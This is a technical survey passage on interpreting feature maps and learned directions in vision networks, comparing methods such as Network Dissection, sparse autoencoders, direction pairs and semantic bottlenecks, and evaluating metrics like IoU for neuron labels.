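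The test covered all 512 maps of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20K's validation photographs and list of concepts. In the highest of the five ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's masks and 0.070 with human masks. In the lowest range, it was 0.212 and 0.219, respectively. Four other segmentation models gave values between 0.064 and 0.082 in the highest range. A hundred participants also rated the formulas from 1 to 5. Formulas from both kinds of mask scored 3.53 for how many of their concepts appeared in the active regions. Those from the model's masks scored slightly higher than those from human masks on whether the concepts were at the right level of detail (3.19 against 2.98).

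The two kinds of mask can produce different formulas even when their scores are similar. They led to the same labels 82 to 91% of the time in the three lowest ranges, but only 70% in the fourth and 56% in the highest, where the formulas are supposed to be most informative. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same box. Others are errors, as when the segmentation model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. A slightly higher IoU with the model's masks is also weak evidence that its labels are better, because two neural networks could make similar mistakes about the same photograph.

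The main advantage is that a user can add a missing concept. Map 1 seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were not in ADE20K's list, and its formula contained "trade name" instead. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and repeated the search, the new concepts appeared in the formula and the IoU rose from 0.093. The search would have left them out if they had fitted worse than the old ones.

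The label assigned to a map depends as much on the probe photographs as on the list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to probe a network trained only on birds, and one map matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the typical score for the scene network. The map evidently responds to something about pool tables, but classifying birds does not require representing them.

### Several meanings or a closer fit

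Raising the maximum formula length can't lower the best possible IoU, because the shorter formulas remain available. La Rosa and colleagues warn that length alone can inflate the score. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore not evidence that maps have several meanings unless a comparison supports it.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gain from adding concepts. At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept with OR raises the score only if the map is active on more than 5.6% of the pixels the concept adds. That threshold is low in absolute terms, but it is 11 times the map's average activation rate of 0.5%. A common object such as a car would rarely exceed it by chance. A concept with ten example images might, especially when the search covers over a thousand concepts.

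Scoring on held-out photographs would settle this part of the question, as it would for the greedy search, because only terms that reflect what the map responds to would also raise the IoU on new photographs. Mu and Andreas computed their scores on the same photographs that their search used.

A formula that passes this test could still describe a map with a single meaning. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would probably pass on new photographs even if the map responded only to rails, because all three objects have them. Mu and Andreas may have missed a shared pattern like this in some of the 31% of maps they judged polysemantic. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to find labels, gives one map in a Places365 ResNet-18 the label "cab", with "rapeseed" in second place. Taxis and rapeseed fields are both often yellow, so the map may respond to that colour.

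An easy check is to add the suspected common feature to the concept list, as with the shop windows. If "yellow" alone matched the map as well as the whole list did, there would be no need to assign the map several meanings. A stronger check uses images for which the two explanations predict different activations. If the map responds to yellow, a yellow raincoat should activate it, and if the map responds to cabs, a black cab should activate it.

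Mu and Andreas ran a similar test by editing photographs, but they looked at the network's answer instead of the map's activity. One map that contributes to the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the ResNet-18's answer from "corridor" to "clean room", as the formula predicted. The same edit did not work on other networks trained on Places365, so the pairing seems specific to this network. But colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks, which suggests that they learned the same bias from the training photographs.

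## Replacing feature maps with other axes, including in scene-parsing networks

A map whose best description is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" may be a bad axis for reading the layer. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes at random, most matches with concepts disappeared. But a carefully chosen set of axes, each a weighted sum of the maps, might match more concepts than the original maps do. For example, one axis might represent "bed" instead of ten maps. Concept vectors are axes of this kind, but finding them requires labelled examples of every concept. Several methods find axes without labels and name them afterwards.

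### Searching for a better rotation

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, observe that a patch of a photograph that shows a car doesn't also show a plane or the sky. So if every axis matched a concept, only a few axes would be active at any one position. They look for axes with this property, in the hope that these will match concepts.

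Each axis $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$ and a threshold $b_i$, which together make a detector with an output between 0 and 1:

$$y_i=\sigma(w_i^{\mathsf T}x-b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the list of responses at one position. The weight lists have length 1 and stay at right angles to one another, so with as many axes as maps the method is choosing a rotation of the layer (or a mirror image of one). It divides the outputs at each position by their sum to get shares $q_i$, and then adjusts the weights and thresholds to make two averages small:

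$$\mathcal L_{s}=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i\qquad\qquad \mathcal L_{ma}=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 y_i$$

The first is the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when a single detector accounts for all the activity. The second is low when the detectors that do respond have outputs close to 1. With four detectors, the losses behave like this:

| Outputs at one position | Entropy loss | Activation loss |
|---|---|---|
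| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

One detector that is active everywhere would also get a perfect score on both, so later versions of the method penalise detectors that respond too rarely or too often. A patch of a red car should activate both "car" and "red" (the second row of the table), but the entropy loss penalises this, and that problem is harder to fix. The objective is therefore only a rough stand-in for interpretability, and the axes have to be labelled afterwards to tell whether it works.

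### Sparse autoencoders

A rotation can't provide more axes than there are maps, so it doesn't relieve the shortage of maps in a layer such as conv5. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites each list of responses as a combination of a few directions from a much larger stock. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form:

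$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the responses $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$, with one number for each learned direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to get $\hat x$, an approximation of the original responses. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)$$

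The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so using a direction lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

Suppose a layer has two maps and the autoencoder has three directions of length 1: bed (1, 0), lamp (0, 1) and curtain (0.71, 0.71). A position has the responses (1, 1). Reconstructing them from bed and lamp incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but using curtain alone incurs only 1.41, so the penalty favours curtain. That is correct if the photograph shows a curtain there, but a lamp in front of a bed could produce exactly the same responses, and then curtain would be wrong. Fitting more concepts than maps into a layer always carries some risk of this error.

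Newer variants mostly change how they enforce sparsity. Top K, one of those listed in *ESSI* (2026), keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers have also applied autoencoders to models other than classifiers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses them on the image encoder DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the multimodal model LLaVA.

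*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the convolutional feature maps of a ConvNeXt that sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. ConvNeXt is a sensible choice because Godfrey and colleagues had found that rotating its axes made them easier to interpret. The network's last stage has 768 maps on a 7 by 7 grid, so each photograph produces 49 lists of 768 numbers. The autoencoder represents these lists using 8,192 directions and preserves 99.8% of their variance on test photographs.

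Several of the directions respond mainly to a recognisable part of a particular kind of aircraft. One direction responds to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, with some activity around the engines, and another to the rear landing gear of the Dash 8, along with patches of its fuselage. Separate directions respond to windows on business jets and windows on airliners. "Landing gear" is still spread over several axes, as "lamp" was spread over six maps in Zhou's scene network, and some of the axes are still polysemantic. Sharma selected eight directions for close study partly because they were easy to interpret, so the experiment does not provide an estimate of how many of the 8,192 are interpretable.

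Naming a direction from a few examples is also risky. Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and found a direction that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a direction that was active on the same Brazilian pictures, but its strongest responses in ImageNet were to lamps.

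### Reading a concept and writing it

A single direction per concept is not quite enough, because the best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the one along which the network represents it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both. In the simplest version of their model, the responses at a position are

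$$x=\alpha s+\beta d$$

where $\alpha$ is how strongly the concept is present, $s$ is the encoding direction in which the network writes it, and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. To read $\alpha$ without interference, a decoding direction $w$ has to satisfy $w^{\mathsf T}s=1$ and $w^{\mathsf T}d=0$.

A layer might have two maps, where a bed raises only the first, $s=(1,0)$, and bright light raises both, $d=(1,1)$. With a bed strength of 3 and a brightness of 2, the responses are (5, 2). Their dot product with $s$ is 5, which mixes the bed with the light. Their dot product with $w=(1,-1)$ is 5 − 2 = 3, the correct bed strength. But $s$ is the right direction for strengthening the bed alone. Adding $s$ to the responses gives (6, 2), which raises the bed strength to 4 and keeps the brightness at 2. Adding $w$ gives (6, 1), which raises the bed strength to 5 but also lowers the brightness to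 1.

The second map in the example has as large a weight as the first, even though a bed has no effect on it. The weights in *Net2Vec* are decoding weights, so a map with a large weight may only cancel out something else. Most counts reported for concept vectors are of the maps needed to decode a concept such as "bed", which can differ from the number of maps that a bed changes.

If $z=w^{\mathsf T}x$ is the decoded strength, the encoding direction can be estimated from how each map varies with it:

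$$\hat s=\frac{\text{cov}[x,z]}{\text{var}[z]}$$

In the two-map layer, this gives (1, 0) if beds and brightness vary independently, but real concepts often don't. For example, a position that shows a car doesn't show a tree, so a covariance over all positions would treat the absence of trees as part of "car". Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore compute it only over the positions where the detector finds the concept. On synthetic data with known concept strengths, this correction recovered the true encoding directions, while the uncorrected formula was less reliable.

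Similarly, sparse autoencoders read features with the encoder's rows and write them with the decoder's columns. To edit one feature of an image's representation $x$, Stevens and colleagues change the feature's value in $f(x)$, decode the result, and add back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Without the last step, the edit would also introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

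### Pairs of directions in a Places365 network

The 2025 method still aims for few detectors to respond at any position, but no longer requires their weights to be orthogonal. It also uses the layers above. For each photograph, it shifts the responses to a point where every detector is at its decision threshold, and it favours directions that make the network's resulting scene prediction as uncertain as possible. The reasoning is that if the detectors track what the network uses, removing all their evidence should leave the network with no basis for predicting the scene. One variant, reported in the table below, allows this shift only along the encoding directions.

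Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They learned the directions from Broden's photographs without the annotations, then used the annotations to label the detectors by Network Dissection, with the usual IoU threshold of 0.04. They compared the results with the 512 original maps and two classical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). PCA picks perpendicular directions along which the responses vary most. NMF writes the responses as sums of non-negative patterns. The NMF row uses 448 patterns because 512 would just reproduce the original maps.

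| Axes | Interpretable detectors | Distinct concepts | Distinct objects | Distinct scenes | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maps (512) | 414 | 204 | 43 | 135 | 0.69 |
| PCA (512) | 180 | 63 | 13 | 15 | 0.25 |
| NMF (448) | 372 | 194 | 46 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Direction pairs (512) | 407 | 269 | 66 | 165 | 0.81 |

The new axes produce seven fewer interpretable detectors than the original maps, but these detectors cover more distinct concepts because fewer of them share a label. For locating objects, the relevant gain is in distinct object concepts, which rise from 43 to 66. Most of the 269 concepts are scenes, which the network was trained to name. A scene label covers a whole photograph, so a "bedroom" detector might be responding to anything commonly found in bedrooms.

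Precision, the share of a detector's active positions that have its label, rises from 0.69 to 0.81 with the new axes, which suggests that they mix fewer concepts together. Recall, the share of labelled positions that the detector finds, is 0.20 for both sets of axes. Scene labels partly explain the low recall, since a detector that responds only to beds would miss most of the positions labelled "bedroom". Even so, a typical detector misses most of the positions with its label, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one axis alone represents the concept.

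The size of the gain also depends on the network. In the Places365 ResNet18, the number of distinct concepts, averaged over all IoU thresholds, rose from 18.7 with the original maps to 37.0 with the pairs. In a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, it rose only from 10.3 to 10.8. These comparisons use one layer per network, so it isn't clear whether scene training, the architecture or the tuning of the method explains the difference.

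To check that each detector matched its paired encoding direction, the researchers repeatedly altered photographs to increase the detector's output and recorded how the layer's responses changed. The cosine similarity between this change and the encoding direction was above 0.7 for about 90% of the pairs in ResNet18 and in an EfficientNet. This is decent evidence that the detector and the encoding direction correspond to the same concept, but it can't confirm that the concept is labeled correctly.

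### Comparing single neurons and directions with human observers

Network Dissection scores axes only by how well they match words in its list. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had people judge the axes instead. They picked 80 neurons (here, feature maps) from 43 layers of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied NMF to the whole layer's responses to those images, which gave ten directions. The direction that was most often strongest became the neuron's "distributed" counterpart.

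In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction on one side of the screen, nine that barely activated it on the other, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to choose the new image that shared the visual elements of the strongly activating group. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed data from the 393 who passed their practice and attention checks. Each of these participants did 40 trials with either neurons or directions.

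| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct, single neurons | Correct, distributed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: basic task | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: similar object classes on both sides | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: natural images plus synthetic visualisations | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment matched the object classes of the strongly and weakly activating images as far as ImageNet's labels allowed. Without this matching, if the weakly activating images are all monkeys, a participant can rule out a monkey without knowing what the neuron detects. With it, directions had an advantage of 8.9 percentage points, reducing errors from about 24% to 15%. The advantage was larger than in the first experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In all three experiments, directions helped more in deeper layers, which are the ones of interest for locating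 objects.

The design somewhat favours the directions. The researchers derived each one by splitting up the images that activate a particular neuron, then chose the neuron's most common component. One would expect this procedure to produce a purer set of images, so the result shows that splitting works but is weaker evidence of how a full set of axes for the layer would compare with all its maps. Colin and colleagues are also careful about the word "interpretable" and regard the score as a measure of visual coherence, because people can group pictures correctly without being able to explain what the pictures have in common.

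### Semantic bottlenecks in scene parsers

All of these methods leave the network as it is and change how a researcher reads it. Researchers can also change the network so that its own channels match concepts. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, did this for networks that parse street scenes into classes such as road, building and car. They inserted a narrow layer, called a semantic bottleneck, into a trained network, so that all later layers have to work from the bottleneck's few channels.

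In the supervised form, the researchers choose the concepts. They picked 70 that seemed useful for street scenes: 11 materials, such as metal and brick, and 59 parts, such as car wheels and building windows. They excluded whole objects that were already output classes. They trained a linear layer on an extended version of Broden to detect the 70 concepts from the existing feature maps, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They then inserted this layer and retrained the layers above it on Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street photographs with 19 classes.

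Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, added an unsupervised form that needs no concept labels. A softmax makes the channels at each position compete, and a temperature $T$ controls how fiercely:

$$a_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

With inputs of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. Training lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.01, so the network gradually has to rely on one active channel per position. Only penalising the entropy of the outputs worked much less well. A PSPNet street-scene parser trained that way scored 76.0, but its score fell to 25.8 when the researchers kept only the strongest channel at each position. With the falling temperature, the same change lowered the score by 0.3 points. Some versions place two or more of these layers side by side, so each position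 has one active channel in each layer. Two layers of ten channels can distinguish 100 combinations, so those versions still allow a small distributed code.

The cost in accuracy is low. These are the mean IoUs over the 19 classes, with the best unsupervised version at each location:

| Location of the bottleneck | PSPNet, supervised | PSPNet, unsupervised | MS-OCRNet, supervised | MS-OCRNet, unsupervised |
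|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| After stage 4 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| Latest location tested | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

PSPNet normally has 1,024 maps after stage 4. Replacing them with 70 named channels lowered the score by 0.2 points, and the unsupervised version used only 14 channels in practice. After retraining, a street-scene parser can evidently be accurate without a widely distributed code, but the original 1,024 maps may still have represented wheels and windows in a thoroughly distributed way.

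### Measuring alignment with AUiC

Network Dissection's fixed cut-offs don't suit channels whose outputs are all 0 or 1. In one unsupervised bottleneck, it assigned concepts to only 4 of 25 channels. Losch and colleagues' replacement, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC), assigned concepts to 20. For each channel and concept, it tries many activation thresholds and keeps the one with the highest balanced score

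$$m=\tfrac12\big(\text{IoU}_{\text{concept}}+\text{IoU}_{\text{background}}\big)$$

where the background is every pixel outside the concept. Each channel $k$ gets the concept with its best score, $m_k$. AUiC then measures what fraction of the $K$ channels exceed a required score $\xi$, averaged over all values of $\xi$ from 0.5 to 1:

$$\text{AUiC}=\frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[m_k\ge\xi]\,d\xi=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,2m_k-1)$$

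The right-hand side is easier to interpret because $2m_k-1$ equals the concept IoU minus a penalty for errors in the background, which is 1 minus the background IoU. Three channels with balanced scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would contribute 0.8, 0.2 and 0, for an AUiC of 0.33. The penalty is tiny for small parts, so a channel trained to detect hair, with a balanced score of 0.55, has a concept IoU of only a little over 0.10.

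Unsupervised bottlenecks raised AUiC for the Cityscapes classes from about 0.1 to 0.6 in the latest layers, the six-fold gain that Losch and colleagues emphasize. Their channels correspond to things like roads, buildings and people. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the network is trained to output those classes, and a layer with one active channel per position is close to an early version of that output. Supervised bottlenecks did better on Broden's wider range of concepts, raising AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2. In stage 3, only supervised bottlenecks helped.

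A supervised channel may carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In the 2019 experiments, bottlenecks built from concepts irrelevant to street scenes did worse than those built from relevant concepts when there were few channels, but the difference was negligible with 86 channels. The later layers can presumably extract what they need from the exact values of almost any 86 channels. A PSPNet with a supervised bottleneck at its latest location scored 74.7 with raw channel values but only 43.0 with a softmax, which exaggerates the leading concept and suppresses the others. Much of the useful information seems to lie in weak responses that the channel names don't describe.

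The concept names partly predict which classes are affected when the concepts are removed. Setting all positive evidence for building parts and materials to zero after PSPNet's fourth block reduced the IoU for buildings from 91.4 to 0 and for walls from 51.4 to 2.8, while cars barely changed. Removing the car-related concepts reduced the IoU for cars from 93.9 to 0 and for trucks from 81.1 to 5.6.

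### Linear segmentation on ADE20K

Current vision models offer another way to read objects out of late features, and ADE20K is one of the standard tests. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large vision transformer trained without labels and evaluates it with the usual protocol. The model stays frozen while a single linear layer learns to assign a class to each image patch from that patch's final features. The score is the mean IoU over the classes, and a high score means that weighted sums of the features separate classes such as beds and walls.

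The linear layer's score doesn't show how many features each class needs. For a model with 768 features per patch, a linear layer for ADE20K's 150 benchmark classes has 115,200 weights. The score would be the same whether "bed" depended on five of the 768 features or on all of them. Inspecting the trained weights wouldn't show how many are needed either, because weight decay during training tends to spread the weight over redundant features.

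The score also doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because a linear layer can undo the kind of random rotation that removed most of Network Dissection's matches. A model could therefore get a record score on ADE20K whether each object has its own axis or is spread over all of them.

As with concept vectors, information may be present even when a linear readout scores low. In *DINO-MVR* (2026), which segments medical images with a frozen DINOv3, replacing a small nonlinear readout with a linear one caused the largest drop of any change tested. *INSID3* (2026) trains no readout and instead uses frozen features to find, in new photographs, whatever an example mask marks. On COCO photographs, DINOv3 did much better at this than DINOv2, Stable Diffusion and two other models. Its features must therefore be consistent across images, which the greedy search never established for AlexNet's maps.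 However, that consistency could belong to the features as a whole rather than to any single one.

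## Checking whether a score or label can be trusted

A high score for "bed" may mean that a feature map responds to beds, or only that the scoring formula gives high scores too easily. To check, researchers have scored labels they knew were wrong, applied several measures to the same feature map, and tested labels on new photographs. Intersection over union (IoU) detects wrong labels better than most alternatives. The other checks give less reason to trust the labels, because feature maps with convincing labels often respond to many other things.

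### The "pets" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes 18 metrics in a common form. Each metric compares how strongly a neuron responds with whether the concept is present, across a set of images or pixels. A "neuron" here can be a feature map, a weighted sum of maps or any other single number that a network computes.

In one example, a neuron responds only to pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three.

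| Label | Recall: share of active pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet" because it doesn't count the three animals that leave the neuron inactive. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, since it doesn't count cases where the neuron is active but the label doesn't apply. IoU counts both kinds of mismatch and is the only one of the three measures that scores "pet" above every other label.

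"Precision" and "recall" are used here as if the label predicts the neuron's activity. Zhou and colleagues treated the map as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. The 84% "precision" of their "lamps" map is therefore recall in this framework, and it doesn't account for lamps that leave the map inactive.

IoU also loses its advantage if the test leaves out pictures without the concept, as Xie and colleagues' recognition scores and the segmentation scores in *Net2Vec* do. The pets neuron's IoU for "dog" rises from 0.67 to 1 when only the two dog pictures are scored.

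### Scoring labels that are wrong on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of a concept's correct labels to simulate a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones to simulate a description that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases.

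The researchers counted the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. These are averages for real neurons in eight settings, which include image and language models:

| Metric | What it measures | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
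| Recall | share of active images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | share of fitting images that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | share of images on which label and neuron agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Inverse AUC | chance that a fitting image activates the neuron more than another image does | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| IoU | overlap divided by union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | how closely label and response strength follow a straight line | 99.4% | 99.9% |

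IoU, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve all pass. The other metrics fail or give mixed results, mostly because they handle rare concepts badly. For example, if a concept appears in one image in 1,000, deleting half its labels lowers the accuracy of a perfect neuron by only 0.0005.

IoU did much worse on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, whose correct labels are the scene names. Halving the labels lowered IoU for only 56.8% of these neurons, whereas it lowered correlation for 99.1%. A strict activation cut-off could explain this. Suppose a scene has 100 images and a neuron is active on only five, all of them correct. The IoU is 5/100, or 0.05. Deleting half the labels leaves 50. If three of the five active images keep their labels, the IoU rises to 3/52, or 0.058.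 If only two do, it falls to 2/53, or 0.038. The two outcomes are about equally likely, so IoU would fall only about half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to Network Dissection's 0.5% cut-off. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and every active pixel of a map lies on it, the IoU is 0.10. Deleting half of the concept's pixels at random lowers the IoU only to about 0.09, whereas doubling their number lowers it to 0.05. For large objects, IoU at this cut-off is therefore much more sensitive to labels that are too broad than to labels that are too narrow.

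For the 512 maps in the last convolutional stage of the same ResNet-18, IoU fell in 99.8% of cases when half the labels were missing. That figure is less impressive because these maps have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues used whichever label had the highest IoU. Scores chosen that way could hardly do anything but fall. They also averaged each map over the whole image and used scene names as labels, so the result doesn't show how IoU behaves with pixel masks of objects.

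A further comparison tested how consistently each metric scores correct labels above incorrect ones, mostly for output neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the strength of every response, while IoU reduces each response to active or inactive. Cosine similarity has a serious flaw, which is that it changes when all activations shift by the same amount, even though such a shift has no functional importance. In a network that recognises birds, adding 1 to every activation lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.04.

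### How measures disagree about the same unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They recorded responses to 721,536 correctly classified photographs in conv5 and in two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. One measure was precision in Zhou's sense, the share of a unit's strongest images that belong to one class. Another, CCMAS, compares the average response to a class, $\mu_A$, with the average response to everything else:

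$$\text{CCMAS}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

The two can give opposite verdicts:

| Unit | CCMAS | Share of the 100 strongest images from one class |
|---|---|---|
| conv5, map 0 | 0.55 | 77% |
| conv5, map 78 | 0.75 | 5% |
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 11% |
| fc7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 97% |

CCMAS depends heavily on how many images a unit is inactive for. A unit that responds to one photograph of a lamp and to no other image has a perfect CCMAS of 1 for "lamp", even if the dataset contains a thousand other lamps.

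Looking only at its strongest images would overstate how well unit 1199 of fc6 detects Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show a Monarch, but those are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and another 72 don't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, as measured by informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The unit's informedness is 0.82 at that threshold, yet about 99% of the images above it are not Monarchs.

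These figures are compatible because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. An informedness of 0.82 equals a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is better than the 85.6% of Bau and colleagues' airplane map. The same unit is right 98% of the time for its strongest responses, 91% of the time if Monarchs and other images are equally common, and about 1% of the time when the rarity of Monarchs is taken into account.

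People's impressions of what a unit detects can also disagree with its scores. Gale and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate each unit and asked volunteers whether they saw a familiar object. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the conv5 maps. They saw dogs in the images for map 183, and the photograph that activates the map most strongly shows a retriever, but the map's CCMAS is highest for computer monitors.

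For scene networks, Gale and colleagues took maps that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" and ran them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belong to the three bus classes. The table gives examples from the two networks trained on Places365:

| Network and map | IoU with "bus" in Broden | Bus images that activate it | Other images that activate it | Buses among its 100 strongest images |
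|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| VGG-16, 191 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 |
| VGG-16, 131 | 0.04 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 8 |
| GoogLeNet, 824 | 0.17 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, 791 | 0.11 | 98.3% | 71.4% | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, 194 | 0.11 | 100.0% | 85.3% | 2 |

The last two maps have the same IoU, but the images that activate them most strongly include very different numbers of buses. Part of this difference may come from the use of different photographs, since the IoUs are based on Broden and the other columns on ImageNet.

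Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That is reasonable if a detector has to find most buses and respond to little else. However, their counts of non-bus images that activate the maps exaggerate the problem, because they include any response above zero, while Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5%. Of the 100 images that activate one map most strongly, 53 are buses, compared with an average of 0.3 expected by chance, which is strong evidence that the map's activity is related to buses. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a few of the non-bus images might have a bus in the background. The maps carry useful evidence about buses, but none of them could represent "bus" on its own.

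### Labelling neurons by concept induction

Pascal Hitzler, a co-author of the greedy-search study, has since worked with colleagues at Kansas State University on a method that tests its labels on new images. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet50V2 on ten ADE20K scene classes and reached a validation accuracy of 86.5%. They labelled the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer, which is dense, rather than convolutional feature maps. Each neuron produces one number for the whole photograph, so it has no active region to compare with a mask.

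The method, concept induction, compares photographs that activate a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum (the positive group) with photographs that activate it to at most 20% (the negative group). A program called ECII links the objects listed for each photograph to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. It then uses logical reasoning to search for a class, or a combination of classes, that describes the positive photographs but not the negative ones. The score, called coverage, is the share of photographs that the description sorts correctly.

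In this toy example, two photographs activate a neuron. One contains a crosswalk, a road and a car, and the other contains a crosswalk and a bicycle. Two other photographs leave it inactive, one with a road and a car and one with a bed. "Crosswalk" sorts all four correctly, so its coverage is 1. "Road" sorts two correctly, so its coverage is 0.5. The hierarchy also allows the label "vehicle", which includes both the car and the bicycle. It sorts three correctly, so its coverage is 0.75.

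Coverage is the same as accuracy, which fails both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. If few photographs strongly activate a neuron, a description that fits almost none of them can score close to 1. Neuron 60 received the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images that Dalal and colleagues found for the label activated the neuron.

### The check on web images

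For each label, Dalal and colleagues downloaded pictures from Google Images and ran 80% of them through the network. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of these pictures activated the neuron. They then used the remaining pictures to check whether the neuron responds more strongly to its own label's pictures than to those for other labels, using a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of numbers.

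Of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels, 19 passed the significance test at p < 0.05, and the "building" neuron did not. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with an InceptionV3 network and ten scene classes from SUN2012, another annotated collection. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the significance test. The two studies used different networks and different photographs, so the increase from 20 to 32 confirmed labels can't be attributed to either difference.

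Many of the confirmed neurons also respond to pictures found with other labels:

| Dataset and neuron | Label | Label's pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, 1 | crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| ADE20K, 22 | skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| ADE20K, 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| SUN2012, 22 | dishwasher | 96.2% | 24.6% |
| SUN2012, 23 | fence | 98.75% | 77.85% |

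In the ADE20K study, "activates" seems to mean any response above zero. The captions mention 80% of the maximum, but the percentages match those that a later paper by the group gives for responses above zero.

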